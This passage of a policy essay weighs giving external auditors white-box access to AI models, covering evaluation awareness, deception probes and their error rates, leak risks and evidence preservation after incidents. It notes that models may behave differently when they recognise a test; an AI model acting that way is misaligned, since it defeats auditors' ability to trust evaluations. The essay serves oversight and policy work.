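The developer also has to stop automatic deletion before 30-day logs expire. If the text is in a customer's account under a zero-retention contract, the developer can't do this itself and has to ask the customer to preserve the text. If nobody recorded the activations during the runs, no law requires the developer to recreate them, although the Commission could request the access needed to do so.

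### Should auditors have white-box access?

The strongest reason for white-box access is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one of three weaknesses of testing only a finished model. The model's chain of thought may not reveal that awareness, as in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for destructive actions. An auditor who can read activations can also look for it there, and one who can steer the model can test whether the awareness changes the results.

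White-box access would also let auditors check companies' claims about their own monitoring. If a developer reports that its probe misses 3 percent of attacks, an auditor could run the probe on examples the developer has never seen. Without access to activations, the auditor would have to trust the developer's figure or ask the developer to run the test.

The most serious objection is that every additional person or machine with access to weights or activations makes a leak more likely. Companies also worry about trade secrets. According to Reuters, the measures they have discussed include having their employees watch evaluators at work. This would reduce the risk of leaks but could also make employees less willing to talk.

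These objections apply much more strongly to giving auditors a copy of the weights than to letting them take readings through a service on the developer's own computers. Auditors would still need a way to check that the service runs the right model.

Another objection is that the readings are hard to interpret. No one has measured how often a natural language autoencoder's claims about a model's motives are wrong, and a probe's error rate can be very different on unfamiliar text. An auditor who reported that a probe had found no deception might give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. This is a good reason not to require a clean reading before release, but a weaker reason to deny access, since outside researchers could help measure the error rates.

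Auditors may also need complete transcripts and access to employees more than they need white-box access. After the attack on Hugging Face, the first transcripts that METR's investigators received left out most of the relevant activity. Complete transcripts helped them more than activations from an incomplete set would have. Von Arx similarly notes that employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. A law that guaranteed access to activations but let the company choose the staff, dates and questions would not solve the worst problems of that investigation.

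A sensible rule would therefore give auditors white-box access when they need it to test a particular claim, and would keep the weights on the developer's machines. The Commission's regulation comes close, because it requires access to suit the aims of each evaluation, but it does not require developers to preserve the evidence. Requiring them to keep the weights and complete token records for a fixed period after a serious incident would cost far less than recording activations all the time, and would let an auditor take most of the same readings later.
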